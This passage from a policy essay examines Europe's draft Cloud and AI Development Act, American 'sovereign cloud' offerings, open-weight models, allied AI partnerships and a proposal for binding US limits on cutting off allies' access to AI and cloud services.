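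If governments leave most services at level 1 in their national risk assessments, Amazon and Microsoft can go on selling much as they do now. That seems quite likely at first, because a ministry that demands level 3 has to find a European supplier and pay for the move. Many ministries also know too little about the services they already use, as the Dutch auditors found.

The draft gives European suppliers only a small advantage in other purchases. Public bodies would have to consider how much a bidder contributes to Europe's own technology industry. Inside Global Tech reports that the suggested maximum for this is 15 points out of 120, so a European company with a clearly worse or more expensive product would still lose.

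The act would also make it easier to build data centres, with the aim of at least tripling the EU's capacity by about 2030. Faster permits would help American companies as well, so Europe could host far more computing power without owning a larger share of it. The Commission's stated objective for ownership is only that European companies' market share should rise by 2035, and it doesn't say by how much.

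The European Commission acknowledges that earlier data-protection enforcement led to tighter contracts and controls on transfers, but "produced compliance solutions rather than concrete changes". CADA goes further by taking the provider's ownership into account, though a European-owned service may still run on American chips and software.

None of this is law yet. Members of the European Parliament set out their aims for the act on 11 November, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). A week later, European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress. Parliament and the member states have to agree on a text, and most of the rules would apply a year after the act enters into force. Even if they agreed by mid-2027, public bodies wouldn't have to follow the rules before mid-2028.

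### Sovereign clouds from American companies

American companies are trying to keep these customers by selling what they call sovereign clouds. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has its own management. EU residents operate it, and Amazon plans to allow only EU citizens to do so in future. Google offers options ranging from extra controls on its ordinary cloud to an "air-gapped" version that works without an outside connection. It also lets local partners run its software, including S3NS, a French company that the defence group Thales controls.

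These products differ in what the United States controls. Amazon still owns its European cloud, so a US court or government department can give orders to the parent company. A French company owns and runs S3NS, but the software comes from Google. A customer with an air-gapped system could keep working for a while after a cut-off, but without security updates the system would become less safe with each newly discovered flaw.

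The partner model, in which a European-owned company runs American software, may prove the most important under CADA. A company like S3NS could plausibly qualify for level 3, since only level 4 clearly requires European control over how the software develops. A government could buy a level 3 service in good faith and still depend on Washington to allow software updates.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models provide a more complete escape, because nobody can withdraw a file that a customer has already downloaded. The best ones are mostly Chinese. Woodward and Rogoyski report two further results from the British and American tests of Kimi K3. On a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for the previous best open-weight model. But it never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious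 result an attacker can achieve. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated company network with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5.

This is a large gap, but it only concerns hacking. The testers also switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to see the most the models could do. An ally's security team that uses the ordinary version gets a more restricted product, so it might lose less by switching than the test suggests.

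Running such a model still usually requires American hardware. Even at half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill 1,400 gigabytes of memory, and an Nvidia H100 processor has 80. A ministry would need at least 18 of these processors to load the model, and many more to serve thousands of employees. Once it owns them, however, it can keep using them for years whatever Washington decides.

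Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are a more capable but more politically exposed hedge than people commonly assume. Washington could press allies to drop Chinese models, as it did with Huawei's network equipment, and Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing new ones. Allies would keep the versions they had, but these would fall behind. Open-weight models therefore protect allies very well against a sudden cut-off, but less reliably over several years.

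### Pooling resources with other allies

Allied companies can also form partnerships, as Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha have done. Both sell AI models to companies and governments that want to keep control of their data. A partnership like this gives two medium-sized countries a larger market, and neither the US nor the Chinese government can order the companies to turn off their models for everyone abroad.

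Backing their own AI companies doesn't free allies from American suppliers. Nvidia, which makes the processors these companies need, is also an investor in Canada's Cohere. In 2024 Canada promised Cohere up to C$240 million for computing power, and Cohere chose a new Canadian data centre run by the American company CoreWeave. If Washington restricted chip exports, Cohere could keep running its existing models but would struggle to train much larger ones.

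The cost of keeping up is an even bigger problem. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. After five years at that rate, the leading model would cost 32 to 525 times as much as today's. Aleph Alpha had already stopped competing to build the largest models in 2024. Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries can realistically control how and where they run AI, but can't train models at the leaders' pace. That control can protect ordinary public services, but these countries would still depend on others for the strongest cyber defence tools.

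### What Europeans say and what they buy

Europeans have talked about digital sovereignty for years while buying more digital services from the United States. American exports of digitally deliverable services to the EU rose from $113 billion in 2015 to $251 billion in 2025, according to the Canadian Shield Institute's *Europe Wants Digital Sovereignty; Trade Data Reveals Deepening Digital Dependence* (2026). The institute compares this with the EU's largest goods exports to the United States, which include $192 billion of medicines and $45 billion of road vehicles.

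Adjusted for American consumer price inflation, the increase is roughly 60 percent rather than 122 percent. The total also includes much more than cloud services and software, because "digitally deliverable" covers any service that a company could supply remotely, whether or not it did. Some of the total is payments from American companies' Irish subsidiaries to their parent companies, which can change for tax reasons. However, those subsidiaries' sales within Europe don't count as American exports.

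The figures also end before the Greenland crisis and the order to Anthropic, so they can't show how Europeans reacted to either. A few later decisions suggest the reaction has been mild. Britain's tax authority signed its ten-year contract with Amazon in March 2026, two months after Trump had threatened Britain with tariffs over Greenland. The International Criminal Court is replacing Microsoft Office, but it decided to do so while under American sanctions.

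Rising purchases are consistent with the theory, since governments haven't yet acted. In Clayton and colleagues' model, private firms keep buying the hegemon's service until their governments stop them, because each firm counts only its own costs and ignores how its choice affects the country's bargaining position. CADA would be the first EU law to make public bodies consider who controls their cloud provider, and even that would leave most private companies free to choose.

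### Objections from American business and allied defence

American companies and their supporters argue that Europe is using security as an excuse to favour its own industry. European Parliament Research reports that the organisations that consider the draft discriminatory are mostly from outside the EU. The argument has some merit, because the Commission openly wants European providers to gain market share. But Washington has similar rules at home. Amazon runs a separate cloud for American government customers, which is located in the US and operated only by US citizens. "Shutdown" is also hard to justify as a description of the draft, because its lowest level would remain open to American companies.

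Chavez, who once led public policy at Google Cloud, objects more convincingly that Europe could spend years and billions of euros on ownership rules, use worse technology in the meantime, and still depend on American chips and software. A hospital that puts off using a helpful AI system until a European one is available goes without its benefits to protect against a cut-off that may never happen.

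Defence officials have another reason for caution, because allied forces plan to fight alongside American ones and need systems that can exchange data with them. NATO bought an air-gapped Google cloud for its analysis and training centre in Poland in November 2025. Two months later its secretary general, Mark Rutte, told members of the European Parliament that anyone who thought Europe could defend itself without the United States should "keep on dreaming". He was talking about military power in general, but money that governments spend on replacing software isn't available for air defence.

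CADA could sharpen this conflict, because defence is among the sectors in which governments may ask for higher levels. An army could then have to choose between a European cloud it controls and an American one that works better with its main ally's systems. Armed forces seem to prefer the compromise in the NATO contract, which is American software in a building they control. This protects them reasonably well against snooping and sudden outages, but it doesn't help much in a long dispute with Washington, when they would need updates.

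### A promise from Washington

Chavez argues that only Washington can limit these powers, because they belong to the US government. Under Chavez's proposal, Washington would accept binding limits on using them against allies and trusted partners. The limits would cover systems that the public depends on, and would apply as long as those partners kept to agreed security rules.

For cut-offs, the main rules would be these:

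- **Reasons.** Washington could act only for specific causes, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, a serious security breach or the theft of model weights.
- **Notice.** It would normally warn the partner, name the law it was using and give the partner time to fix the problem. In a narrowly defined emergency it could move faster.
- **Lesser steps first.** It would try slowing a service or handing it over under supervision before a complete cut-off. AI systems that hospitals and other essential services rely on would keep running.
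- **Narrow orders.** If it wanted to restrict a whole model, it would have to explain why and limit the order to particular uses or users where possible.

The order to Anthropic would have failed several of these tests, since it gave no warning and applied to every foreigner at once.

American investigators seeking data would normally go to the foreign government body or hospital that owns the files, not to its cloud provider. The owner could then challenge the request. Justice Department guidance from 2017 already recommends something similar. This wouldn't work for secret intelligence, where telling the owner defeats the purpose, so Chavez wants Congress to write into law the existing limits on surveillance and the right to have a complaint reviewed, which now rest on an executive order.

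Washington could test these rules in the American AI Exports Program, which gives diplomatic and financial support to selected packages of American AI technology. Each deal would include the government's promises, and the companies would have to offer customer-held encryption keys, plans to keep the service running and a practical way for customers to leave. Chavez hopes a few such deals in Europe would persuade the Commission to let American providers qualify for CADA's middle levels.

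The draft's wording makes that difficult, because a trusted country must have no measures that compel a provider to disrupt its service. Under Chavez's rules, Washington would promise to use such measures rarely but would still have them. The Commission would have to read the condition generously, or Parliament and the member states would have to change it. They might reasonably do so, because almost every government, including European ones, can order its companies to stop serving someone.

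### Whether allies could believe it

Washington has accepted limits on its financial power before. After newspapers revealed in 2006 that the US Treasury was collecting European payment data from SWIFT, allied governments obtained limits on what it could take and European oversight of its requests. Washington agreed because Europeans objected and had something it wanted. This suggests that allies get better promises when they have some leverage of their own.

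Other promises have lasted only as long as a president wanted them to. In 2023 Joe Biden ordered AI companies to share their safety tests with the government, and Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office. Trump signed a trade agreement with Canada and Mexico in his first term and imposed tariffs on both countries in his second. Chavez accepts that an administration can overnight cancel a promise that exists only in a programme or an executive order, while the laws that allow cut-offs remain in force. Chavez therefore proposes starting with individual deals and later asking Congress to make the rules permanent.

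A law would be more believable, but it would still need an exception for emergencies, and presidents have declared emergencies freely. A court might eventually find that a president had broken the law, but by then an allied hospital would have been without its service for months.

Allies could trust a promise more if breaking it were technically difficult or immediately expensive. Washington's promise not to degrade the civilian GPS signal was unusually strong because it ordered satellites that lacked the ability to do so, and a later president couldn't simply change the setting. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to let allies hold copies of a model's weights on their own machines. American companies would resist this because the weights are their most valuable secret, and Washington would worry about theft. Both might agree to share an older model, which is worth less to thieves.

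CADA could penalise the United States for breaking a promise not to cut Europeans off. If the Commission recognised the United States as a trusted country, it would have to suspend or change that decision once Washington no longer met the conditions. American companies would then risk losing their level 3 contracts across the EU, which would give them a strong reason to lobby against a cut-off. The penalty would grow as Europeans bought more from them under the promise. But it would work only if European governments had alternative suppliers, because a ministry without one would ask for an exemption instead of cancelling its contract. Building some European capacity and accepting an American promise are therefore more compatible than the two sides of the debate usually acknowledge.
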